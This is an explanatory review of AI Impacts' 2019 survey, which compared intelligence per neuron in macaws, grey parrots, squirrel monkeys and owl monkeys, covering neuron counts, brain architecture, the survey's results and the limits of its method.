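# The AI Impacts investigation of bird and primate intelligence per neuron

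## Why compare birds with primates: neuron counts and brain architecture

On 11 February 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, published *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*, a comparison of birds and primates by the researcher Tegan McCaslin. A blog post followed on 28 February, and the group last updated the report in May 2020. McCaslin asked whether a bird and a monkey with similar numbers of neurons, or nerve cells, are about equally intelligent even though their brains are organized differently. The report covered parrots and left corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, for future work.

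*Primates vs birds* (McCaslin, 2019) points out that birds are far ahead of primates in intelligence relative to brain volume, because they fit more neurons into a walnut-sized brain than a monkey fits into one four times as large. Comparing their intelligence per neuron is harder. If primates were far more intelligent than birds with the same number of neurons, that would suggest intelligent brains are difficult to design and also take a lot of resources to run. Rough equality would mean that evolution found at least two designs that work, which would interest people who wonder how far AI can advance by scale alone.

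### The parts of the brain

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and both lineages kept much of that ancestor's brain. The spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain, which regulate the body and handle basic movement and sensation, are similar in the two groups. Both also have a cerebellum, a structure full of small, tightly packed neurons at the back of the brain. The cerebellum helps control movement, which anatomists long thought was its only function, but more recent work indicates that it also plays a part in human thinking.

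The forebrain sits above the midbrain. Its lower part, the basal ganglia, probably dates back to the common ancestor of birds and mammals. Its upper part, the pallium, is responsible for most flexible behaviour and is organised differently in the two groups. Most of the mammalian pallium is neocortex, a sheet of six layers in which neurons also line up in vertical columns. Birds have no neocortex, and under a microscope most of their pallium looks like clusters of neurons.

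A century ago, the neurobiologist Ludwig Edinger took those clusters for a sign of a primitive brain. He believed they had evolved from the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia involved in instinct and basic movement, and gave them names such as "paleostriatum", or old striatum. They actually evolved from the pallium. According to Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*, an international group of experts did not press for new names until 2005, when they argued that the old ones were holding back research.

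### More neurons or better design

AI Impacts sorted the usual explanations for why species differ in intelligence into two families. In the "More is Better" family, cleverer species have more brain tissue, neurons or connections between neurons. Some of these theories use absolute amounts, while others use amounts relative to the body, such as the ratio of brain to body mass, or the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is typical for its body size. AI Impacts favoured neuron count as the simplest candidate. Relative size can still help to distinguish between animals whose brains are about equally large, since a species with a large brain for its body has probably faced strong selection for intelligence. But that selection would have had to improve the brain in some way other than enlarging it.

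Such improvements belong to the other family, "Structural Improvements", which might include a larger forebrain relative to the rest of the brain, neurons arranged in layers instead of clusters, finer changes in wiring or development, different electrical behaviour in the neurons themselves, or more folding of the cortex. Both kinds of change surely contributed to intelligence, but their contributions are hard to separate. Among primates, the neuron count varies a great deal while the basic plan stays the same, so a correlation between count and ability within that group cannot show how much the plan contributes. A monkey and a lizard differ in both count and plan, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects either.

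A fair test therefore needs two architectures with similar numbers of neurons. AI Impacts also varied brain size, choosing a larger-brained and a smaller-brained animal from both birds and primates. If the smaller brain with one architecture outperformed both brains with the other, the natural explanation would be architecture. It would be neuron count if the two larger brains outperformed the two smaller ones.

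Birds are the only animals that allow this test, because other large-brained mammals also have a neocortex, and no other living animals with a different brain architecture have a comparable number of neurons. The overlap in neuron counts between birds and primates is still narrow, and only five primates with known counts fell within it.

### How researchers count neurons

The neuron counts for birds date from 2016. Anatomists used to count cells by hand in very thin, stained slices of brain, which was very slow and prone to error. The newer method, the isotropic fractionator, turns the brain into a liquid.

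Researchers first preserve the brain chemically and cut it into regions. For birds, the procedure in *Brain size and neuron numbers drive differences in yawn duration* yields five, among them the cerebral hemispheres, the cerebellum and the brainstem. The remaining steps appear in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applied them to eight species of carnivore. A detergent dissolves the tissue and leaves the cell nuclei floating free, one for each cell. Shaking spreads them evenly, so that a small drop represents the whole. The researchers add DAPI, a dye that makes the nuclei glow, and count them in a few drops under a fluorescence microscope. They then find the fraction of nuclei that carry NeuN, a protein that marks neurons. The rest is multiplication:

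neurons in a region = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × fraction carrying NeuN

If the sampled drops imply 10 million nuclei per millilitre, the dissolved region fills 40 millilitres and half the nuclei carry the neuronal marker NeuN, the region had 200 million neurons. Some kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but these neurons are too few to affect the totals much, and the results agree with those of well-run sampling from brain slices. The method destroys the arrangement of the neurons, so it can show whether one brain has more neurons than another but not whether they are better organised.

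*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports neuron counts for 28 bird species. The brains of parrots and songbirds (which include corvids) had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, with a larger share of them in the pallium. The table gives the whole-brain figures that AI Impacts used for its four animals, and the neurons per gram calculated from them.

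| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Brain mass | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g | 106 million |
| Macaw | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g | 150 million |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g | 96 million |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g | 182 million |

These matches rest on counts from only one macaw and two animals of each other species. The macaw and the squirrel monkeys that were counted also had heavy brains for their species. Brain mass averaged 17.0 grams in 20 other macaws and 24.0 grams in 216 other squirrel monkeys. If neuron numbers fall in proportion to brain mass, a typical member of either species has about 2.5 billion neurons. The two species would still match, but their lead over the smaller-brained pair would shrink. A typical squirrel monkey would have roughly one and a half times as many neurons as a typical owl monkey, instead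 of twice as many as in the table.

Flight probably explains why birds' neurons are so densely packed. Carrying extra weight in flight takes energy, which seems to have favoured small, closely spaced neurons. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains get larger, so each added neuron takes up more room than the last. Primates are an exception, which is how they reached high neuron counts without enormous heads. Songbirds and parrots seem to resemble primates in this respect. Ströckens and colleagues (2022) note in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* that the mass of the pallium in these birds rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons.

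### How different the two architectures are

The comparison can test architecture only to the extent that the architectures differ. AI Impacts overstated the difference when it described the bird pallium as having no layers or columns, and McCaslin likened a slice of it to a "structureless blob". The report did note that pyramidal cells, the most abundant neurons in the mammalian cortex, are also common in the bird pallium, and that anatomists were still arguing over how much of the pallium the two groups had inherited from their common ancestor.

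Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, mapped the nerve fibres of pigeon brains with three-dimensional polarised light imaging, which shows the direction in which fibres run. In the areas that process sight, hearing and touch, most fibres crossed at right angles, much as they do in the visual cortex of rats, monkeys and humans. The team then injected tracers, substances that travel along nerve fibres, into the brains of pigeons and barn owls to see which cells connect. They repeatedly found the same small circuit, in which neurons that receive sensory signals connect back and forth with the strips of tissue above them to form a column. Sideways fibres link each column to its neighbours and to more distant regions.

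Outside the sensory areas, the grid broke up into a patchwork. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, put the cortex-like tissue at more than half the volume of the pallium. But this tissue does not include the nidopallium caudolaterale, an unlayered cluster that is the bird's counterpart to the prefrontal cortex. Neurons there hold items in working memory and represent abstract rules. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that a layered cortex may be ideal for handling sensory maps but that complex cognition does not require one.

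This means much of the 2019 premise still holds. Birds and monkeys are most alike in the tissue that processes sight and sound, and least alike in the tissue that matters most for intelligence. Their sensory circuits also differ, since the layer that receives input gets much heavier feedback in birds than in mammals. The 2020 experiments did not include parrots, but parrots probably have the same circuits as pigeons and barn owls, because those two closely match despite being only distantly related.

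Birds and mammals could have similar brain circuits because they inherited them from a common ancestor or because each group evolved them separately. Stacho and colleagues leaned towards inheritance from a small circuit in the common ancestor. Three papers in *Science* reopened the question in February 2025. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) traced how the circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice, using a chemical label in chicks that marks neurons when they form. In the chick's main visual circuit, the neurons that receive input form first, whereas in the mouse other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex join the circuit, but the last to form in the corresponding part of the chick's brain do not. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo. In Stockholm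 University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the result to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately.

The other two papers compared cell types. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes each cell type uses. All three teams found that inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other cells, have changed little since the common ancestor of birds and mammals. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on and make up the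 stations of the sensory circuits, have mostly diverged. Exceptions include those in the hippocampus and the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

The case that birds and mammals evolved similar brain circuits separately depends on how common origin is judged. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues hold that two circuits share an origin only if they arise from the same embryonic region along the same developmental path. Güntürkün and colleagues describe a rival approach, which infers common descent from the identity of the cells and their connections, wherever in the embryo they arise. Zaremba and colleagues found that two parts of the bird pallium in different locations come to resemble each other in gene activity late in development. This is a problem for the rival approach, because it means adult cells can look related for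 reasons other than descent. The best current interpretation is that birds and mammals inherited their lower brain structures and inhibitory neurons, but evolved their sensory circuits and prefrontal areas separately. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková and colleagues, 2022) used counts from 251 species to show that birds and mammals also increased their neuron numbers separately.

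Intelligence evolved separately in birds and primates, so birds provide the second case that the comparison needs. The two brain designs are not unrelated, however, because both groups evolved some of the same features. Güntürkün and colleagues suspect that some of these, such as a prefrontal area with a dense supply of dopamine, are hard to replace. If parrots match monkeys, the thinking parts of the pallium can work without six layers, but this wouldn't mean that any arrangement of three billion neurons could do the same.

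### The energy cost of a neuron

AI Impacts described "hardware" in terms of both neurons and energy, and evidence at the time suggested that a brain's energy use rose with its neuron count. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared the brain's glucose use with neuron counts in six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent, and larger neurons did not use more than small ones. AI Impacts acknowledged that nobody had checked this in birds but thought it was likely to hold, because birds and mammals share so many cell types.

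Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) found in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as a mammalian neuron. Anaesthesia cannot explain the difference, because the birds' consumption was low even when they were awake, according to Cosmos' *Bird Brain*. The mammalian figures would have suggested that bird neurons use more energy on average, since a neuron in the mammalian cerebrum uses roughly ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, and birds have a larger share of their neurons in the cerebrum.

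Kaya von Eugen said in the release *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) that the team had expected bird neurons to use somewhat less glucose because they are small, but that size could not explain such a large difference. Birds' higher body temperature, 40 to 42°C compared with 36 to 37°C in mammals such as rats and humans, may contribute. Güntürkün and colleagues note that warmth reduces the energy each nerve impulse uses. The full mechanism was still unknown when the measurement was published.

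If parrot neurons are like pigeon neurons in their energy use, the macaw's three billion neurons use about a third as much energy as the same number in the squirrel monkey. If the two animals were equally intelligent per neuron, the macaw would then be far more intelligent per unit of energy. Glucose consumption alone cannot show whether neurons that use less energy also process less information.

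## How the 2019 survey worked and what it found

Researchers had rarely given birds and primates the same laboratory tasks, so McCaslin could not compare test scores. She instead compared the animals' behaviour in the wild, an approach that had worked for primates. In 2011 Reader and colleagues had counted published reports of primate behaviours such as tool use and social learning, and their results correlated with laboratory test results at 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. McCaslin covered only four kinds of animal, and she used people's judgements of how intelligent the behaviour sounded instead of counting reports.

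### Choosing the animals

Of the five primates with suitable neuron counts, three (a galago, a marmoset and a mouse lemur) had too few reports of their behaviour. That left the squirrel monkey and the owl monkey. The blue-and-yellow macaw was the only bird close to the squirrel monkey's 3.2 billion neurons. The grey parrot and the rook, a corvid, matched the owl monkey's 1.5 billion.

McCaslin chose the grey parrot over the rook so that the larger-brained and smaller-brained animals would be equally close relatives in both groups. The two monkeys' lineages split about 30 million years ago, as did those of the macaw and the grey parrot, whereas those of the macaw and the rook split about 80 million years ago. The choice also excluded the rook's family, which has a reputation for using tools in the wild, and tool use ended up determining the survey's result.

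McCaslin expected a twofold difference in neuron count to be large enough to show up in noisy data without making the result trivial. For comparison, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. But when AI Impacts analysed laboratory tests of primates, a twofold difference was about the smallest that reliably went with a difference in measured intelligence. The survey therefore had to pick up an effect that better measurements could only just detect. The gap between typical monkeys of the two kinds is also probably less than twofold.

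### From field reports to a questionnaire

McCaslin searched English-language journals for signs of learning, flexibility, problem solving and social communication. She left out anything that involved training or contact with people, which excluded the famous experiments with Alex, a grey parrot. To find enough material, she searched for each animal's whole genus, the group of closely related species it belongs to. This weakened the link to the neuron counts, because many reports did not identify the species. Some of the "larger" and "smaller" monkeys may have had brains of nearly the same size, since brain mass averages 21.1 grams in one species of owl monkey and 21.4 grams in one species of squirrel monkey. Among macaw species, brain mass ranges from 12.1 to 25.0 grams.

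The literature was also uneven. Squirrel monkeys had the best coverage, while a very large share of the grey parrot material came from two works by one author. Primatologists tended to describe calls and their meanings in detail, and ornithologists treated them more casually. McCaslin noted these gaps but did not try to correct for them.

She sorted the reports into eight categories. Three covered how the animal deals with its surroundings (tool use, navigation and choice of shelter), and five covered how it deals with other animals (group life, mating, care of young, play and defence against predators). For each category she wrote a short summary of what each animal does. Participants scored each summary on a ten-point scale relative to the others in its category, then rated from one to five how much evidence about intelligence each category contained. AI Impacts used these ratings to weight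 the scores.

The summaries omitted brain size and, where possible, any detail that would identify the animal as a bird or a monkey. The questions used the term "cognitive complexity" because McCaslin thought that many people confuse intelligence with rationality or with being well adapted.

Twelve workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took the pilot version, as did a panel of six: McCaslin, Paul Christiano, Finan Adamson, Carl Shulman, Chris Olah and Katja Grace. The panel was not a random sample, and McCaslin, at least, knew which animal was which.

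After the pilot, she cut the eight categories to four. She kept tool use and care of young, merged navigation with shelter, and combined group life and mating into "social dynamics", which also included some details about play. She dropped defence against predators. These cuts followed the opinions of the 12 workers, who had found play uninformative, although the panel had put play among the three most important categories.

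The final version went to 104 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to wait on each page before moving on and were asked to explain the task in their own words. McCaslin analysed the answers of the 77 who had not shown poor comprehension. The published summary lists 83 participants, but AI Impacts does not break down this figure. It probably includes the 77 and the panel of six, although the panel had answered a longer questionnaire.

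### The scores

The panel ranked the squirrel monkey first, with the macaw close behind, then the grey parrot, and the owl monkey clearly last. The pair with more neurons ranked above the pair with fewer, but monkeys took both first and last place.

In the final survey, participants rated tool use as the best evidence of intelligence, 0.6 points above social dynamics, 0.8 above care of young and 1.0 above navigation and shelter on the five-point scale. The table below gives the differences between the animals' average scores on the ten-point scale, with p-values in brackets. A positive number means the first animal scored higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if people in general would rate the two descriptions equally.

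| Comparison | Tool use | Navigation and shelter | Social dynamics | Care of young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey minus macaw | 0.1 (0.79) | 1.0 (<0.01) | −0.8 (0.06) | 0.1 (0.83) |
| Owl monkey minus grey parrot | not compared | 1.0 (<0.01) | −0.9 (<0.01) | no data |
| Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | 3.7 (<0.001) | −0.5 (0.29) | 0.6 (0.16) | no data |
| Macaw minus grey parrot | 3.6 (<0.001) | −0.5 (0.15) | 0.5 (0.19) | −0.4 (0.27) |
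| Squirrel monkey minus grey parrot | 3.7 (<0.001) | 0.5 (0.13) | −0.3 (0.51) | −0.3 (0.38) |
| Macaw minus owl monkey | 3.6 (<0.001) | −1.5 (<0.001) | 1.4 (<0.001) | no data |

The top two rows compare animals with similar neuron counts. If architecture made no difference, these numbers should all be near zero. They are near zero for tool use and care of young, where only the larger-brained pair could be compared. But in both pairs the monkeys scored one point higher on navigation and shelter, and the parrots scored 0.8 and 0.9 points higher on social dynamics, though the 0.8-point difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Birds and monkeys therefore tie overall partly because these opposite differences cancel out.

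AI Impacts reported both differences but concluded that neither group was clearly better or worse at any particular kind of demanding behaviour. It allowed that the groups might differ in abilities tied to an animal's way of life. For example, an owl monkey's brain and a grey parrot's might do equally well in the body of an ostrich, but the owl monkey's would be much worse at living as a grey parrot.

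Gaps in the literature could explain the monkeys' lead on navigation, since McCaslin found little about how far either parrot travels. Finding a route through the air may also take different skills from finding one on the ground. Gaps are a poorer explanation for the parrots' higher social scores, because ornithologists' lighter treatment of calls should have made parrots look less sophisticated.

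The next two rows of the table compare larger and smaller brains within the same group. Outside tool use, none of the differences is significant, and their direction varies. The larger-brained animals did slightly better on social dynamics, by 0.6 points among the monkeys and 0.5 among the parrots. The smaller-brained animals did better on navigation and shelter, by 0.5 points in both groups, and the grey parrot also scored higher than the macaw on care of young. The average advantage of the larger brains across navigation and social dynamics is almost zero.

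The animals may still have differed in these categories. AI Impacts gives most of the differences a margin of 0.4 points. Judging by the p-values, this appears to be a standard error, so the true difference could easily be 0.8 points higher or lower. For instance, the survey did not find a moderate effect of neuron count on social behaviour, but it was too imprecise to rule one out.

Blogger Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Neurons And Intelligence* emphasised that the survey rated birds with more neurons above primates with fewer, which is true of the macaw and the owl monkey. Without tool use (the bottom row), however, the macaw's 1.4-point lead on social dynamics is offset by a 1.5-point deficit on navigation and shelter.

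### Why tool use carries the result

The larger-brained animals scored 3.6 or 3.7 points higher than the smaller-brained animals on tool use, more than twice the largest difference in any other category. Tool use also had the greatest weight. The survey's main finding, that people judged the larger-brained animals to be more intelligent, depends almost entirely on this category.

In the tool-use category, participants compared descriptions of an animal using a tool with a statement that nobody had recorded any tool use. Owl monkeys and grey parrots apparently shared a score because nothing distinguished them. AI Impacts acknowledged that comparing a behaviour with its absence may have exaggerated the gap. Both animals probably solve problems in ways that resemble tool use but are too subtle for observers to have recorded.

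AI Impacts followed a common convention of treating tool use as absent until proven present, and advised readers who disagreed to take the scores for owl monkeys and grey parrots as a lower bound. It also offered other explanations for the missing records. Both animals are warier of unfamiliar objects than squirrel monkeys and macaws, so they have fewer chances to find a use for one. Scientists have also studied them much less in the wild than squirrel monkeys. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because wild macaws are poorly studied too, yet people have reported them using tools.

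Grey parrots can use tools in captivity. *Tool-Using by the African Grey Parrot* (Janzen and Pond, 1976) describes a pet that scratched the back of its head with splinters of wood up to four centimetres long. AI Impacts cited this case, but its survey excluded evidence involving contact with people.

Bastos, Claessens and colleagues later searched YouTube for parrots using tools, and reported the results in *Evidence of self-care tooling and phylogenetic modeling* (2025). They found 17 species not previously known to use tools, which raised the total from 11 to 28. One was the Timneh grey parrot, which belongs to the genus that McCaslin searched. All the birds were pets scratching themselves, most often with a moulted feather. Pet parrots often have no companion to preen places they can't reach, so they may have a reason to use tools that wild parrots seldom have. Bastos and colleagues argue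 that scratching with a tool is as good a sign of the ability to use tools as other kinds of tool use, though nobody has seen wild parrots do it.

The same study gives some support to McCaslin's choice of evidence, since it suggests that tool use may be related to the brain. After the researchers adjusted for how much attention each species had received, parrots with larger brains for their body size were more likely to use tools. But relative brain size is not the same as neuron count, so this relationship cannot show that the macaw's extra neurons explain its lead over the grey parrot.

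The evidence for squirrel monkeys raises a further problem. *The interface between morphology and action planning* (2021), an experiment on how monkeys grasp cups, uses them as the less dexterous comparison to capuchins, "with little evidence for tool use". The best-documented exception is a captive-born laboratory population described by Buckmaster, Hyde and colleagues (2015) in *Cup tool use by squirrel monkeys*. In that population, 39 of 57 monkeys used plastic caps as cups to hold pieces of food, and four of those also used them for water. The monkeys often picked up a cup before fetching food and set it down on a perch afterwards instead of dropping it, which may indicate planning.

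The monkeys lived at Stanford University, according to *Monkey manners*, a University of Georgia news item. In it, the psychologist Dorothy Fragaszy says it was no surprise that one monkey would put food in a cup by chance, but she did not expect the monkeys to do it routinely.

These monkeys may well have been the survey's example. AI Impacts accepted observations from environments that mimic the wild, and the Stanford monkeys lived in an enclosure designed to resemble trees. AI Impacts also described some of its evidence as an impressively novel use of an unfamiliar object, which fits a monkey using a plastic cap as a cup. If these monkeys were the example, the survey counted captive tool use for squirrel monkeys but not for grey parrots. Using the cups would still be evidence of intelligence, but a difference of 3.7 points would partly reflect which kinds of captivity McCaslin allowed.

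### Seventy-seven raters and four animals

The very low p-values for tool use indicate that another group of raters would probably score the same descriptions in much the same way. But the survey was meant to reveal something about brains, and for that purpose the sample was four animals, two birds and two monkeys. Adding raters would measure opinions of those four more precisely but would add no information about other birds and monkeys.

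This problem is familiar in other fields. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments in which scientists play recorded calls to primates, gives the example of testing 40 animals with two recordings, each representing a different type of call. The result applies only to those two recordings, however many animals respond, because either recording could have some unusual feature. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same argument about brain scanning, where the sample size depends as much on the number of images or sounds as on the number of people.

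Four animals are too few to show much about whether tool use is connected with neuron count. Two of the four had recorded tool use. If there were no connection, the two with more neurons would still be the tool users one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two animals out of four.

The survey also could not isolate the effect of neuron count, because it covered only four animals, two in each group. Garland and Adolph (1994), in *Why Not to Do Two-Species Comparative Studies*, warned biologists against drawing conclusions about adaptation from only two species. The squirrel monkey has more neurons than the owl monkey, but it is also bolder with new objects and better studied, and either difference could affect its score.

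Biologists usually deal with this by comparing many species and allowing for how closely they are related. According to *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*, such analyses tend to perform poorly with fewer than 20 species. In 2019 there were only five suitable primates to choose from, so no survey matched for neuron count could have reached 20 species.

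### McCaslin's defence and conclusions

AI Impacts defended its use of untrained raters by citing studies of how well people judge each other's intelligence. In one, people's ratings of their spouses correlated at 0.6 with intelligence test scores. In another, the correlation was 0.3 for acquaintances and 0.38 for strangers who had only watched a short video of the person reading from a script. At a correlation of 0.38, ratings account for about a seventh of the variation in scores. One person's rating is therefore weak evidence, but the average of many ratings can be useful.

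McCaslin expected ratings of animals to be less accurate than this, but not drastically so. People rating other people know what ordinary human behaviour looks like, and they can use signs of status that reflect others' judgements. But the students in such studies are hard to rank because they differ little in intelligence, and raters may not rate their competitors honestly.

The strangers in the video study watched the person they were judging, whereas the survey's participants read one researcher's summary of what other researchers had chosen to publish. If a summary made an animal sound too clever or too dull, all 77 raters would make the same error, and averaging their ratings would not remove it.

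AI Impacts could not check the ratings against test scores, because hardly any existed for the four animals. It proposed trying the method on species whose ranking is less in doubt, such as humans and chimpanzees, or on primates already ranked with a test battery, a set of cognitive tasks given in the same way to several species. McCaslin wrote in her blog post that she was pleased the survey had confirmed her intuitions and that noise had not obscured the results, but that nobody had validated it. Agreement with her intuitions is not independent support, because she had selected the evidence and taken part in the pilot.

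McCaslin concluded that the data did not support the idea that one brain architecture is greatly superior, and that they weakly supported the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. She saw this mainly as evidence against the belief that primates are exceptional, not as conclusive evidence that birds and primates are equally intelligent per neuron or that many other brain designs would work. She also noticed that evolution seemed to have gained a lot from adding neurons instead of fine-tuning brains of a given size.

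The claim about architecture is better supported than the trend favouring more neurons. It still holds when tool use is excluded, because neither monkeys nor parrots lead consistently in the remaining categories. However, each group leads in some of them, which is weaker evidence than a tie in every category would be. The trend favouring more neurons does not hold without tool use, because the animals with twice as many neurons had no consistent advantage in the other categories.

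AI Impacts also warned against extending the result to other birds and primates. Both monkeys came from the Americas, and the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia may have brains that differ in important ways. Corvids might have improvements that parrots lack. No bird brain has more neurons than those of the smaller primates, perhaps because birds have to fly, or because the design works less well at larger sizes. Even a perfect match between macaws and squirrel monkeys would not show that a bird's architecture could support a brain with as many neurons as an ape's.

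## Does an equal neuron count mean equal intelligence?

McCaslin matched the four animals by the number of neurons in the whole brain. But many of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where mammals have a far larger share of their neurons than parrots do. If intelligence depends mainly on the pallium, neither pair was well matched.

### Whole-brain and pallial counts

Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018) describe this difference in *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. Parrots have about 1.6 pallial neurons for every neuron in the cerebellum, songbirds about 1, other birds 0.7 and mammals 0.26. The two monkeys in the survey have ratios well above the mammalian average but below those of the parrots.

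| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Pallial neurons | Share in the pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 61% |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 1.3 billion | 42% |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 0.85 billion | 53% |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 0.44 billion | 29% |

The macaw has about 1.4 times as many pallial neurons as the squirrel monkey, and the grey parrot has almost twice as many as the owl monkey. The macaw and squirrel monkey counts came from unusually heavy brains. Adjusting for this lowers the counts to about 1.6 billion and 1.1 billion, but the ratio between them stays about the same.

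If the parrot and the monkey in each pair are equally intelligent, the squirrel monkey matches the macaw with 30 per cent fewer pallial neurons, and the owl monkey matches the grey parrot with about half as many. The same survey result therefore suggests equal intelligence per neuron if the whole brain matters, but an advantage for the primate design if only the pallium matters.

Alternatively, the animals may not be equally intelligent. Pallial neuron counts put the four animals in the same order as AI Impacts' panel did, except that the panel placed the squirrel monkey just above the macaw. They would also explain why the owl monkey came so far behind the grey parrot, which whole-brain counts cannot. But this is weak evidence, because four of the 24 possible rankings agree with the pallial order at least this well, so a random ranking would match this closely one time in six. The larger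 group of raters also did not clearly rate the grey parrot above the owl monkey.

The choice between the two counts depends on how much the cerebellum contributes to intelligence. In primates, the cortex and cerebellum grew larger together, along with the brainstem relays that connect them. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues found that the equivalent relays are not enlarged in parrots, but that the medial spiriform nucleus, another relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum, is much larger than in other birds. Primates and parrots have therefore strengthened this connection through different relays, perhaps for fine control of movement as well as for thinking. This is a reason not to ignore cerebellar neurons, but it does not show that each one contributes as much to intelligence as a pallial neuron.

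### Corvids and associative neurons

Even the pallial neuron count may be too broad a measure. Ströckens and colleagues counted neurons in separate parts of the forebrain in carrion crows, hooded crows, rooks, pigeons, chickens and ostriches, with four birds of each species. Ostriches are a useful comparison because they have the largest brains of any bird but no reputation for intelligence.

The team counted neurons in one hemisphere of each brain. Doubling the results gives about 820 million pallial neurons in rooks, 670 million in carrion crows and 600 million in hooded crows. Ostriches have about 420 million, even though their pallium weighs more than three times as much as a crow's. Chickens have about 120 million and pigeons 80 million. Only the rooks had significantly more pallial neurons than the ostriches.

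The gap was wider in the mesopallium and nidopallium, where the three corvids had 480 to 660 million neurons and the ostriches had about 250 million. These areas are mostly associative, meaning that they combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses or sending commands to the muscles. Güntürkün and colleagues think complex cognition may require four features, one of which is a large number of associative neurons.

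These counts fit corvids' reputation for intelligence, but Ströckens and colleagues did not test behaviour. The case rests largely on the contrast with ostriches, and the lack of reports of clever ostriches is open to the same doubts as the lack of reports of tool use in owl monkeys. The counts also show that the rook has almost the same number of pallial neurons as the grey parrot, so it would have been a close substitute, though McCaslin passed it over.

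### Ravens and parrots on a primate test battery

Two teams have given birds the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed to compare small children with chimpanzees and orangutans. In the physical tasks, an animal might track food as cups change places, pick the larger of two amounts, or use a rattle or a bump under a cloth to find food. In the social tasks, it might follow a person's gaze, use a pointing finger as a clue, or copy a solution. Most tasks involve choosing between two or three objects.

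For *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted 15 of the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens. They tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one stopped cooperating during the second round. They then compared the ravens' scores with Herrmann's results for 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The ravens performed about as well as the apes at comparing quantities and reading people's intentions, slightly worse at causal reasoning and communication, and much worse at spatial tasks.

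In the team's statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly were about four and a half times a raven's on spatial tasks and one and a half times on causal tasks. These estimates are imprecise because the study tested so few ravens. On causal tasks, the chimpanzee's odds could be anything from slightly lower than the raven's to two and a half times as high, so the lack of a clear difference there doesn't show that the two species are equally capable.

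A raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a chimpanzee about 7.4 billion. If they were equally intelligent, ravens would have about six times as much intelligence per pallial neuron. A tie between the survey's parrots and monkeys would instead imply that primates have more intelligence per neuron. Corvids might differ from parrots in intelligence per neuron, or apes from monkeys, but more likely at least one of these methods cannot detect differences in intelligence between two animals.

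The parrot results give further reason for doubt. In 2019 Krasheninnikova and colleagues gave the battery to African grey parrots and three kinds of macaw, two of them from the genus in the survey. If more neurons meant more intelligence, the macaws should have beaten the grey parrots. But according to Pika and colleagues, all four species performed at chance level on all six groups of tasks, so the test cannot rank them. Among the individual spatial tasks, blue-throated macaws beat chance on two, grey parrots and blue-headed macaws on one, and great green macaws on none.

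Neuron count cannot explain why the parrots did worse than the ravens, since a macaw has more pallial neurons than a raven. One possible reason is that the ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, whereas the parrots worked with ten familiar people who had not raised them and four assistants they did not know. Another possible reason is that guessing is often rewarded when an animal has only two or three options. In one experiment, marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task when the number of options rose from two to nine, which lowered the success rate of guessing from 50 to 11 per cent.

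The battery also could not be used to complete the survey's comparison, because it had no squirrel monkey or owl monkey scores to compare with the parrots'. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a review of such tests, lists apes, lemurs and monkeys from Africa and Asia among its primates, but no monkeys from the Americas.

### How well the battery separates primates

A good test of general intelligence should clearly separate primates with very different brains. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that macaques and baboons performed much like apes on the battery. Chimpanzees beat long-tailed macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use, although chimpanzees have about nine times as many cortical neurons.

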